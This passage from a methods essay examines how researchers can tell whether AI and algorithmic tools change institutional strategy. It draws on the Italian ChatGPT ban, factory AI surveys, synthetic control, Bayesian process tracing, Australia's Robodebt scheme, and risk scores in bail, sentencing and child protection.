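Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with firms elsewhere in Europe that were in the same industries and had similar size and profitability. They counted a firm as exposed if it was in information or professional services, where AI could do many of the tasks. Shares in exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7% during the ban, relative to less exposed firms and to their European matches.

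More than half of that figure comes from outside Italy, because exposed firms elsewhere in Europe outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7%. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. The estimate also gives more weight to larger firms, so bad news about a few of them could have greatly affected it.

Four weeks of lost work can't explain an 8.7% fall. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all of its profit for four weeks would lower its value by only about 0.5%. Share prices also did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because they expected more regulation. In that case, the fall reflects investors' expectations about future rules, not what any company did without the tool.

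Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found better evidence about financial analysts in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy did use AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, so news about those companies can't explain the difference. But issuing fewer forecasts for a month is a change in work, not in strategy.

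### What a short ban can't show about strategy

Even if everyone agreed about the developers, we could learn little about strategy from the Italian ban. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy banned it, and few companies could have reorganised around it by then. OpenAI was negotiating with the regulator, and people widely expected the service to return. A board that expected it back within weeks would have had no reason to change its plans.

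Losing a tool also doesn't undo the changes an institution made when it adopted the tool. If a chatbot has led a bank to close 50 branches, the bank won't reopen them during a month-long ban, so a study of the ban would find no effect on branches.

A ban can also have effects of its own. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied 18 Stack Exchange communities that prohibited AI-written answers. People asked 13% more questions after the bans, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer in the usual time fell by 3.3%. Ma and colleagues argue that banning AI doesn't simply reverse the effects of adopting it, because the communities still had to compete with chatbots elsewhere. A lasting rule about who may answer is closer to strategy than a month without ChatGPT. But these communities chose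 the rule themselves, so selection is a problem again.

### AI in American factories

An instrument can be useful when there is no sudden event. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of factory managers. About 23% of plants used some AI, such as software that inspects products through a camera. The researchers controlled for other technology, management practices and many other factors, and found that plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use produced 1.33% less from the same workers, equipment and materials.

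Factories choose whether to use AI, so McElheran and colleagues looked for something that made AI easier to adopt without otherwise affecting productivity. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise. The instrument was whether a manager did not give this answer. They argue that having AI expertise doesn't mean a factory was better run in general, because most managers had been in their jobs for over five years and few factories were hiring for AI skills when those managers started.

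With this instrument, the estimated loss from one standard deviation more AI grew from 1.33% to about 44%. The corresponding fall in profit was about $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit.

The 44% applies to compliers, which were only about 3% of plants. Plants that expected large gains from AI would have hired the experts they needed anyway, so the instrument wouldn't have affected them. The compliers were also much less likely than average to have highly digitised information, and AI works badly without good data. So the compliers may in fact have lost far more than other plants did.

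But there is reason to doubt such a large figure, because plants that didn't report a lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI. If this means 0.08 standard deviations on the index, the calculation multiplies any difference in productivity between the two groups by more than 12. Suppose managers of struggling plants tended to name cost as the obstacle instead of expertise, so that plants that didn't report a lack of expertise were 1% less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. That alone would produce an apparent loss of about 12%, and a difference of less than 5% would produce the whole 44%.

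McElheran and colleagues tested the exclusion restriction on workshops making small custom orders and on companies with a single plant, two groups in which the instrument didn't predict AI use. If the instrument affected productivity other than through AI use, it should have done so there too, but they found no significant link. This is reassuring, although these plants may differ from the rest in other ways. McElheran and colleagues don't regard the 44% estimate as definitive either. When they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, AI was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%. A small initial loss is therefore much better supported than a very large one.

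The losses may not last. Manufacturers that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than others. One standard deviation more AI use went with 0.8% more employment over the four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. This comparison leaves out firms that closed and doesn't use the instrument, so the adopters might have grown faster even without AI.

The finding most relevant to strategy is that AI led managers at plants at least 25 years old to abandon established practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. This changes how a plant makes decisions, and it would count as a change of strategy if it lasted. But the estimate depends on the same instrument, and one survey can't show whether the practices came back. Strategy also influenced the effect of AI. Firms already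 trying to grow by entering new markets lost less productivity when they adopted it.

Government policy can also serve as an instrument. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, studied 1,800 Chinese start-ups from 2011 to 2020 and found that those with AI capabilities released more new products. The finding held when they used local governments' AI policies as an instrument for adoption. New products are a better sign of strategy than productivity is. However, a city that promotes AI may also give start-ups cheap offices or loans. If it does, the policy affects new products other than through AI, and the exclusion restriction fails.

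### Trials with workers and trials with businesses

According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), researchers value random assignment because it lets them attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences between the groups. But a trial can only detect effects that differ between the groups.

Suppose a bank holds a lottery among its 1,000 financial advisers and gives 500 of them an AI assistant. Advisers with the assistant serve 20% more customers. When the board sees this, it decides to offer advice to people with small savings, whom the bank used to turn away, and tells all 1,000 advisers to take them on. Comparing the two groups correctly measures how much the assistant speeds up the work, but it can't show the change in strategy, because the board's decision affected both groups equally. A lottery among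 10,000 advisers would have the same problem, because one board would still set the strategy for all of them.

The Copilot experiment at 66 firms had this limitation. Randomising branches would be a little better, because it could reveal decisions that branch managers make themselves, such as whom to hire, though not decisions made at headquarters. Finding out how banks respond strategically to AI would require randomising whole banks.

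Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment that randomised whole businesses, though very small ones. They randomly chose some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to get access to a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant average effect on revenue and profit.

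Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, a difference that the average hid. If the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be about 3.5%, which a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect. If the standard deviation of results across businesses is 50% and half of the 640 entrepreneurs get the assistant, the standard error is 50 × √(1/320 + 1/320) ≈ 4, so the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about 11%.

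The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the entrepreneurs chose and how they carried it out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report in their review that the groups were about equally likely to act on the advice. The assistant therefore seems to have affected these businesses by changing their owners' decisions, for better or worse, and not just by saving time.

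In a business this small, the owner's decisions can amount to a strategy. A tailor who stops repairing clothes and starts making school uniforms has changed the purpose of the business. But researchers can't use revenue and profit alone to tell this tailor from one who does the same work and puts up a better sign. To test for a change of strategy, they would have to record what each business sold, whom it employed and where it spent its money before the trial, then check again well after the first few months.

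Large companies are unlikely to let a researcher decide whether they use AI, but they might accept a free tool. Researchers could offer one to a random half of a group of companies and use the offer as an instrument for adoption. If the offer raises AI adoption from 20% to 50% and the share of companies entering a new market by 3 percentage points, then adoption raised that share by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points among companies that adopted because of the offer. If the companies compete with each other, the researchers could make the offer to every company in some towns and to none in others.

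## What can be learnt from a single institution?

Many claims about AI and strategy concern one bank, one agency or one army, and an average over many institutions can't show whether they are true. Two methods are designed for a single adopter. Synthetic control combines data from institutions that did not adopt AI to estimate how the adopter would have developed without it. Process tracing uses documents, interviews and other evidence to find out how the institution came to change its strategy.

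### Combining institutions into a comparison

Suppose a bank introduces a chatbot at the start of 2024, and two other banks have none. A researcher knows what share of each bank's staff works in branches:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 52% | 50% | 42% |
| Bank A | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Bank B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mix of 20% A and 80% B | 52% | 50% | 48% |

The mix matches the adopter exactly in both years before the chatbot, although neither bank resembles it alone. The estimated effect in 2024 is 42 − 48 = −6 percentage points. Difference-in-differences with equal weights would give an estimate of only −3, the difference between the adopter's fall of 8 points and the two banks' average fall of 5. This estimate is smaller because equal weighting gives too much weight to Bank A, which was shrinking its branches much faster.

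With more banks and more characteristics, a computer finds the weights. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes the usual rule, which is to choose the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₕ vₕ × (adopter's value of characteristic h − weighted average of the others' values)²

The characteristics usually include the outcome in earlier years and other predictors of it, such as a bank's size. Each v sets how much it matters to match one characteristic. To choose the v's, a researcher can calculate weights from the earlier half of the years before adoption and pick the v's whose weights best predict the outcome in the later half. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the method never extrapolates beyond the institutions in the data.

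Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. Out of 16 comparison countries, the mix that best matched West Germany before reunification was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. In the 1980s this mix had an average income per head of $15,802, compared with $15,809 in West Germany and $13,669 in a simple average of all 16 countries. The mix also tracked West Germany closely from 1960 to 1990, but West Germany fell behind it after reunification.

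Publishing the weight given to each comparison country lets readers look for biases. If reunification also drew investment away from Austria, the weighted average of these countries is poorer than West Germany would have been without reunification, and the estimate understates West Germany's loss.

#### What a good fit shows

If the adopter and the mix stay close for many years, through recessions and changes in interest rates, they probably respond to such shocks in the same way. A close match over three years may be luck. With 20 banks to combine, a computer can often find a mix that reproduces three numbers, even if the banks in it have little in common with the adopter. This is called over-fitting. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) proposes principles for preventing it. The risk grows with the number of comparison institutions and with random variation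 in the outcome. Over-fitting is a particular problem for measures of strategy, because an institution that publishes its budget once a year provides only ten observations in a decade.

Even a perfect fit over thirty years doesn't rule out a confounder that arrives with the chatbot, such as a new chief executive.

Researchers can check the fit by pretending that the event happened earlier. When Abadie moved reunification back to 1980 in the data, the new mix still followed West Germany until about 1990, and the gap still opened then. Backdating also helps when an institution acts in anticipation of the event. If a bank began closing branches when it announced its chatbot, the researcher should measure the effect from the announcement. Researchers can also leave out each comparison country in turn. In the reunification study, the estimated effect stayed negative every time.

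The comparison group should contain similar institutions, but not those that adopted a similar tool, suffered a large shock of their own or felt the effects of the adopter's decision. These requirements can conflict, because a bank's closest rivals are the most likely to react to what it does. By 2026 a large bank may have few comparable rivals without AI. If an institution is more extreme than all the others, no weighted average of them can match it. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor, which probably rules it out for the US Army.

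#### The placebo test

With one adopter, the usual standard errors are little help. Researchers instead pretend that each comparison institution adopted AI, build a synthetic control for it and see how large an "effect" they find. Some of these institutions are hard to match even before the supposed adoption, so Abadie recommends comparing ratios:

r = typical gap after adoption ÷ typical gap before adoption

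The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. A bank with a gap of 6 points after adoption and 0.5 before has a ratio of 12. A bank with a gap of 8 points after and 4 before has a ratio of only 2, because its synthetic control was poor from the start. The p-value is then

p = number of institutions with a ratio at least as large as the adopter's ÷ total number of institutions

Because the adopter counts in both numbers, the smallest possible p-value with 20 comparison banks is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 18 it is 1/19, or about 0.053, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level however large the effect is. If one of the 20 banks has a larger ratio than the adopter, perhaps because of a merger, the p-value doubles to 0.095. Researchers should therefore decide which banks to exclude before they see the results. They can also publish the weights in advance, since calculating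 them uses only data from before adoption.

This p-value is a true probability only if every bank was equally likely to be the adopter. Banks choose whether to adopt, so it shows only how unusual the adopter's path was. A placebo can also be hard to interpret. Abadie asks of the German reunification example, "France would reunify with whom?"

*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (Sun, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines the two methods for data on many individuals in each group, such as the employees of several banks. The estimate is valid if either parallel trends holds or a fixed mix of the other groups matches the adopting one. The method doesn't need decades of data, but a shock that hit only the adopting bank would violate both assumptions.

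### Tracing the decision

A chatbot and a reorganisation that arrive in the same month leave the same gap between a bank and its synthetic control. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look inside the bank. Process tracing starts by setting out the steps that the claim implies:

1. The tool produced an output.
2. The people who decide strategy saw it.
3. It changed what they believed or what they were able to do.
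4. They changed the strategy as a result.

In the imaginary tax office, using the software might show that a central unit could check returns from every region. The director reads this in a report, realises that the office no longer needs its branches, and closes them. Each step should leave traces, such as usage logs, meeting papers and successive drafts of the plan. If the director never saw the report and nobody passed on its contents, this explanation is wrong. But the director could also have acted on a supplier's promise of what the software would do, and then the researcher should look for the sales presentation instead of the logs.

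A study of a single institution has to trace the causal chain from the AI tool to the strategy. Bayer (2023), in *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, uses process tracing to study how the US military came to integrate AI, and treats changes in the military's organisation as part of successful adoption. That is a reasonable way to explain adoption, but it doesn't test whether AI caused those changes.

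#### Four kinds of evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Take a bank that closed branches after buying a chatbot. The claim is that the branches would have stayed open without the chatbot, and the rival explanation is that they would have closed anyway. The probabilities here are invented:

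| Test | Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Board papers often mention the chatbot | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The chatbot was answering many customers' questions before the board voted | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | Before the vote, a director privately wrote that the chatbot made the branches unnecessary | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
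| Doubly decisive | The bank closed branches only in regions whose language the chatbot spoke | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

A straw in the wind shifts the odds only slightly, because boards discuss chatbots whether or not they plan to close branches. A claim has to pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it, since the bank might have had a busy chatbot and closed the branches for another reason. A smoking gun strongly supports the claim, but not finding one weakens it only slightly, because most directors don't write such things down. Doubly decisive evidence would nearly settle the matter either way, but it is rare, and in this example it works only if branches in the other regions were losing just as much money.

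#### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should change our minds. In odds form it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 3 that the chatbot made the difference (a probability of 25%). We then find the director's email, which is six times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1 (67%). But the logs show that the chatbot was answering hardly any questions when the board voted. This failed hoop test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so the odds fall to 0.2 to 1, or 1 to 5 (17%), which is lower than before we found the email. The claim could still be true, because the board might have acted on what it expected the chatbot to do.

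The obvious objection to this method is that the ratios are usually the researcher's own judgements, though sometimes there are data to base them on, such as how often directors of similar banks write such emails. In 2021 the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued that Bayesian process tracing, as researchers practised it, introduced more bias than it removed. Defenders such as Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman reply that anyone who calls a document convincing has already made a judgement of this kind, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. I find this reply persuasive so long as researchers report a range of ratios. In the example, a researcher might judge the email to be between 2 and 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The final odds then lie between 1 to 15 and 1 to 3, so even the highest ratio leaves the claim no more likely than it was at the start.

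Critics also object that the odds formula needs explanations that exclude each other, but rival explanations are often true together. For example, a bank can close branches because of both a chatbot and a cost target. The claim in the table is therefore about what would have happened without the chatbot. It is true if the branches would have stayed open, even if the cost target was also necessary for closing them.

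Multiplying ratios is correct only if each one is calculated given the evidence already counted. Three emails with a ratio of 6 each would raise the odds from 1:3 to 72:1. But if the second and third directors copied their remarks from the first, their emails add almost nothing, and the odds are still about 2:1. Such copying is particularly likely in evidence about AI, because one consultant's presentation can end up in a board paper, a speech and an annual report.

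Missing records need similar care. If a bank keeps full minutes of its board meetings and they never mention the chatbot, this is strong evidence against the claim. If the bank keeps no minutes, their absence isn't evidence either way. If somebody deleted the minutes, the researcher has to consider who had a reason to delete them.

A researcher who knows the outcome can also find signs of it everywhere. Registering predictions, with their ratios, before opening the archive can guard against this. Fairfield and Charman doubt that this is necessary, because logically a document supports a claim equally well whether the researcher predicted it or stumbled on it. They are right about the logic, but a researcher who has already read the email may overestimate how likely the claim made it. Registration can't help much when the main documents are already well known, or with evidence that nobody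 thought to predict. In these cases, someone who doesn't know what the documents contain could estimate the ratios.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system was simple automation that followed fixed rules, not modern AI. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI, but advisers at the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough. Robodebt is still a useful test because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, collected far more evidence than researchers usually get, including over 958,000 documents and testimony from 115 witnesses.

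The welfare department had the earnings people reported each fortnight, and the tax office had the pay employers reported over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in that period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. The yearly average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department could demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

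Before Robodebt, according to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and contacted employers before deciding whether someone owed money. They averaged income only in limited circumstances. Under Robodebt, averaging became routine and recipients had to disprove the debt. This was a lasting change in how the department made decisions, so it counts as a change of strategy. The government gave it up in November 2019, shortly before a court declared that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt, and later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

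Did automation create this policy, or did the search for savings lead the government to automate?

#### The case for automation

The version of the claim in which a working automated system created the policy fails a hoop test, because the system would have had to exist before the policy and it didn't. A Cabinet committee approved the policy in March 2015, and Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a manual process as the scheme's first stage. The online system was not fully in use until September 2016.

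The idea of automation came much earlier. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces it to papers that compliance staff at the Department of Human Services wrote between January and March 2014. They wanted to collect tax data online, average people's income automatically and leave recipients to correct any mistakes. The staff had this idea before July 2014, when the minister for social services proposed a committee to develop a government-wide strategy for recovering debts.

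An older form of automation also contributed. For years the department had used computers to match its records against the tax office's, and this produced far more mismatches than staff could investigate. An official wrote in November 2014 that the latest year's data had flagged 260,000 people, while the department had enough staff to review about 30,000. This fits the steps of a process-tracing claim quite well: the matching produced a list, officials saw it, and they concluded that they could recover a lot of money. The Royal Commission thought they were wrong, because a mismatch isn't necessarily a debt and earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

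#### The case for savings

Data matching can't be the whole explanation, because it had gone on for years without leading to such a policy. The government elected in September 2013 had made controlling the budget one of its main priorities. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the compliance branch was under growing pressure to do more reviews, and officials saw social security as a reliable source of savings. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since most governments want savings.

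An email of October 14, 2014 is stronger evidence. A manager in the compliance branch reported that he had met the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to discuss possible budget measures. The discussion had led them to consider the mismatches that nobody had time to investigate, and he asked his staff what policy obstacles stood in the way and what technology they would need. In this account, the search for budget measures came first and the technology was a means to deliver them. I would still not call the email a smoking gun, because staff had been working on the idea for months and may have used the budget as an opportunity to promote it.

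Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of why they wanted the scheme. In June 2014, staff planned to win support for it by appealing to the government's deregulation agenda, so they might have justified it as deregulation in later documents whatever their actual reasons were.

Their response to bad news is more revealing. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. Officials who mainly wanted a better system should have reconsidered averaging. These officials instead removed all mention of it from the proposal and told Cabinet that the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. The predicted savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The National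 Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while preparing the proposal. All of this fits a search for savings, although officials attached to their own project might have done the same.

#### Both were needed

In 2015, staff applied the new rule by hand, so the rule didn't require automation. When the online system later failed to work as planned, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff and carried on. But the government wanted to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three years, which would have taken staff about 29 years at the old method's rate of 30,000 reviews a year. The Royal Commission said that having no officials involved in most cases was "critical to achieving the predicted savings".

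The best explanation is that pressure for savings turned an idea from the compliance branch into government policy, and that the prospect of automation let officials promise savings large enough to interest ministers. If either had been missing, Robodebt would probably have remained a proposal or a much smaller programme. The evidence doesn't support the simpler explanation that ministers set a savings target and officials automated to meet it. An official estimated that the scheme might save nearly A$1 billion, but that was in November 2014, ten months after the first paper, so the estimate wasn't the reason for the idea.

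Even this conclusion depends on incomplete records. Officials held several informal meetings in October 2014 without an agenda or minutes, so the lack of a recorded instruction from a minister is weak evidence that nobody gave one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote that direct evidence was "so lacking" that it had to quote emails and briefs at length, and it recommended new standards for documenting important decisions. The formal records that did survive could also mislead, since a researcher who read only the Cabinet proposal would have wrongly concluded that the rules for assessing income had stayed the same.

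### Combining cases with statistics

Statistical studies and case studies can correct each other's weaknesses. In 2015, the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a way to combine the two using Bayes' rule. They sort cases by what would have happened with and without the cause. A bank that adopted AI and closed branches either closed them because of AI or would have closed them anyway. A statistical study can help estimate how common each type is, and evidence from inside a bank helps determine which type that bank is.

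A study of many institutions can provide an estimate of the starting odds for a single one, which we would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a well-designed study finds that 60% of banks with AI closed branches, and that only 40% of them would have done so without it. If AI never prevents closures, it caused 20 of every 60 closures among adopters. Before we know anything else about a particular bank that adopted AI and closed branches, the odds that AI was responsible are 1 to 2. If we then find a director's email that is six times as likely to exist if AI was responsible as if it was not, the odds rise to 3 to 1.

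Case studies can also reveal things that an average hides. As the example of Ann and the medicine showed, the same average can arise in different ways:

| Share of all adopters | AI never prevents closures | AI sometimes prevents closures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed branches because of AI | 20% | 30% |
| Would have closed them anyway | 40% | 30% |
| Kept branches open because of AI | 0% | 10% |
| Would have kept them open anyway | 40% | 30% |

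In both columns, 60% of adopters closed branches and 40% of adopters would have closed them without AI, so the statistical study can't tell the columns apart. But AI caused a third of the adopters' closures in the first column and half in the second. If researchers investigated many of these closures, they should find more smoking guns in the second column.

They would need a lot of closures, though. With the probabilities in the earlier table, researchers would find the director's email in about 13% of cases if AI caused a third of the closures and in about 18% if it caused half. They would have to investigate more than 500 banks to tell these two rates apart reliably. With the doubly decisive evidence, the rates would be 35% and 50%, and about 80 banks would be enough. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about individual banks from a few detailed case studies but little about banks in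 general.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers know how often each kind of evidence appears when AI was the cause and when it wasn't. Humphreys and Jacobs's method lets them treat these probabilities as uncertain and revise them as they study more cases, but if the data contain little information about the probabilities, the answer still depends heavily on the initial guesses. It may help to study banks that adopted AI and kept their branches. If AI saved branches at some of these banks, perhaps by making small branches cheaper to run, evidence of that is more likely to be found there than at banks that closed their branches.

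## Did algorithms change how government agencies decide?

Courts, child protection agencies and police forces adopted algorithms years before ChatGPT existed, and they keep a record of every case. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of decisions that officials made with and without an algorithm's help. Most of the tools in these studies are statistical scores, some simple enough to add up by hand, so the results are weak evidence about today's language models. But it is still common in government for software to advise and an official to decide.

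### Kentucky's bail scores

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the person must put up money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, the officers used a checklist based mostly on the person's criminal record. It gave each case up to 24 points and rated it low, moderate or high risk. A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 required judges to consider this rating and recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

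According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. She also found that the share of defendants who got out of jail at all rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it.

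Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, investigated which part of the law had changed judges' decisions. The checklist already existed, and the law did not change how it worked. Albright used about 131,000 cases, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Release without money bail rose by 15 points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. They made up 90% of cases, so the rise is equivalent to 13.5 points across all cases (0.9 × 15), which fits Stevenson's figure. However, the data cover less than three months before the law, so they are a weak check on earlier trends.

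Some judges had not asked for the risk ratings until the law required it, and hearing the ratings may itself have changed their decisions. To separate that effect from the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared cases just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, cases just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2.

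Part of that increase could come from more judges hearing the ratings. We can estimate how much from the line between low and moderate risk, because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there grew by 2.0 points to 9.9, which suggests that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases (1 − 2.0/9.9). Even if the ratings caused the whole 6.5-point gap in those cases, extending them to the other 20% would add only 6.5 × 0.2/0.8, or about 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges released 16% of defendants just above the line without money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

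Albright thinks the recommendation worked by reducing blame. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. On the ladder, this is a change in individual decisions, and the cause was a rule that politicians attached to the algorithm. The score ranked defendants by risk, but it couldn't determine how many should go free. The legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail, recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, whereas a cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

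### Adopted by law, overridden in practice

A law can require officials to look at a score without making them follow it. Kentucky judges could reject the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk." If judges had always followed it, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail would have risen from 31% to 100%. A 15-point rise is about a fifth of that increase.

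Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared nonviolent offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off under which the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

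Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. They used difference-in-differences, with offenders who weren't eligible for the score as the comparison group. Both results can be right, because judges locked up fewer people with low scores and more people with high ones, and a comparison at the cut-off can't show that these changes cancelled out. They found no robust evidence that offenders committed fewer new crimes, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

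Judges gave an alternative to jail to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for one based on their risk score. They also consistently departed from the score by being more lenient toward young defendants. Young people score as high risk because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges kept doing so even though the designers had left that goal out of the score. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 points it would have risen if judges had followed the score completely.

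Sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall, even though the scheme allowed only for longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if they were lenient, much like Albright's explanation for Kentucky. In the version of their study published in 2024, they report no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

Officials who override a score may know something it leaves out, or they may be wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of private information. Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When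 the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after.

A judge's discretion matters less when an agency takes the decision away from the judge. Albright (2022) studied a Kentucky programme that released some defendants automatically. The programme cut pretrial jail time by more than 25 person-years a year, with no detectable effect on new arrests, although defendants missed about 364 more court dates a year. Automatic release changes who decides, so it is closer to a change of strategy than any advisory score is. But the state made that change when it wrote the programme's rules, so it wasn't a later effect of the tool.

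### New Jersey's bail reform

On January 1, 2017, New Jersey's courts began using the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts from nine factors whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The same reform almost abolished money bail, let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail, set deadlines for bringing people to trial, and created a service to supervise released defendants.

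New Jersey's court system reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 44%, from about 8,900 at the end of 2015 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Every court got the algorithm's score and the statute at the same time, so data from New Jersey cannot separate their effects. The research organisation MDRC, which evaluated the reform in 2019, therefore estimated the effect of the whole package.

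The timing is another reason for caution. The number of prisoners fell by 3,900, and about 1,700 of that drop happened by the end of 2016, before any court had to use the score. Police and judges may have been preparing for the new law, or something else may already have been reducing the jail population.

The effects of the score and the statute can be separated only where one changes without the other. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment for each case, while the law stayed the same. Seeing the assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions. The trial involved a single judge, so it can't show that the score had no effect in New Jersey, but it makes the statute the more likely cause of most of the change there. The large shift in who went to jail in New Jersey was a change of policy, and the state's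 voters and legislators had chosen that policy before the courts had the tool.

### Child protection

American child protection agencies receive far more reports of neglect and abuse than they can investigate. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that, if the county investigates, it will remove a child from home within two years. Staff use the score for reports that mainly concern neglect, because state law requires them to investigate every report of abuse. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

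Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before the tool and checks whether later results depart from it. Like other before-and-after comparisons, it could attribute to the tool the effects of other changes that happened around the same time.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked more narrowly whether the tool changed the gap between Black and White children. They used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving White children, and this gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, a gap of 6.4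 points shrank by 3.1.

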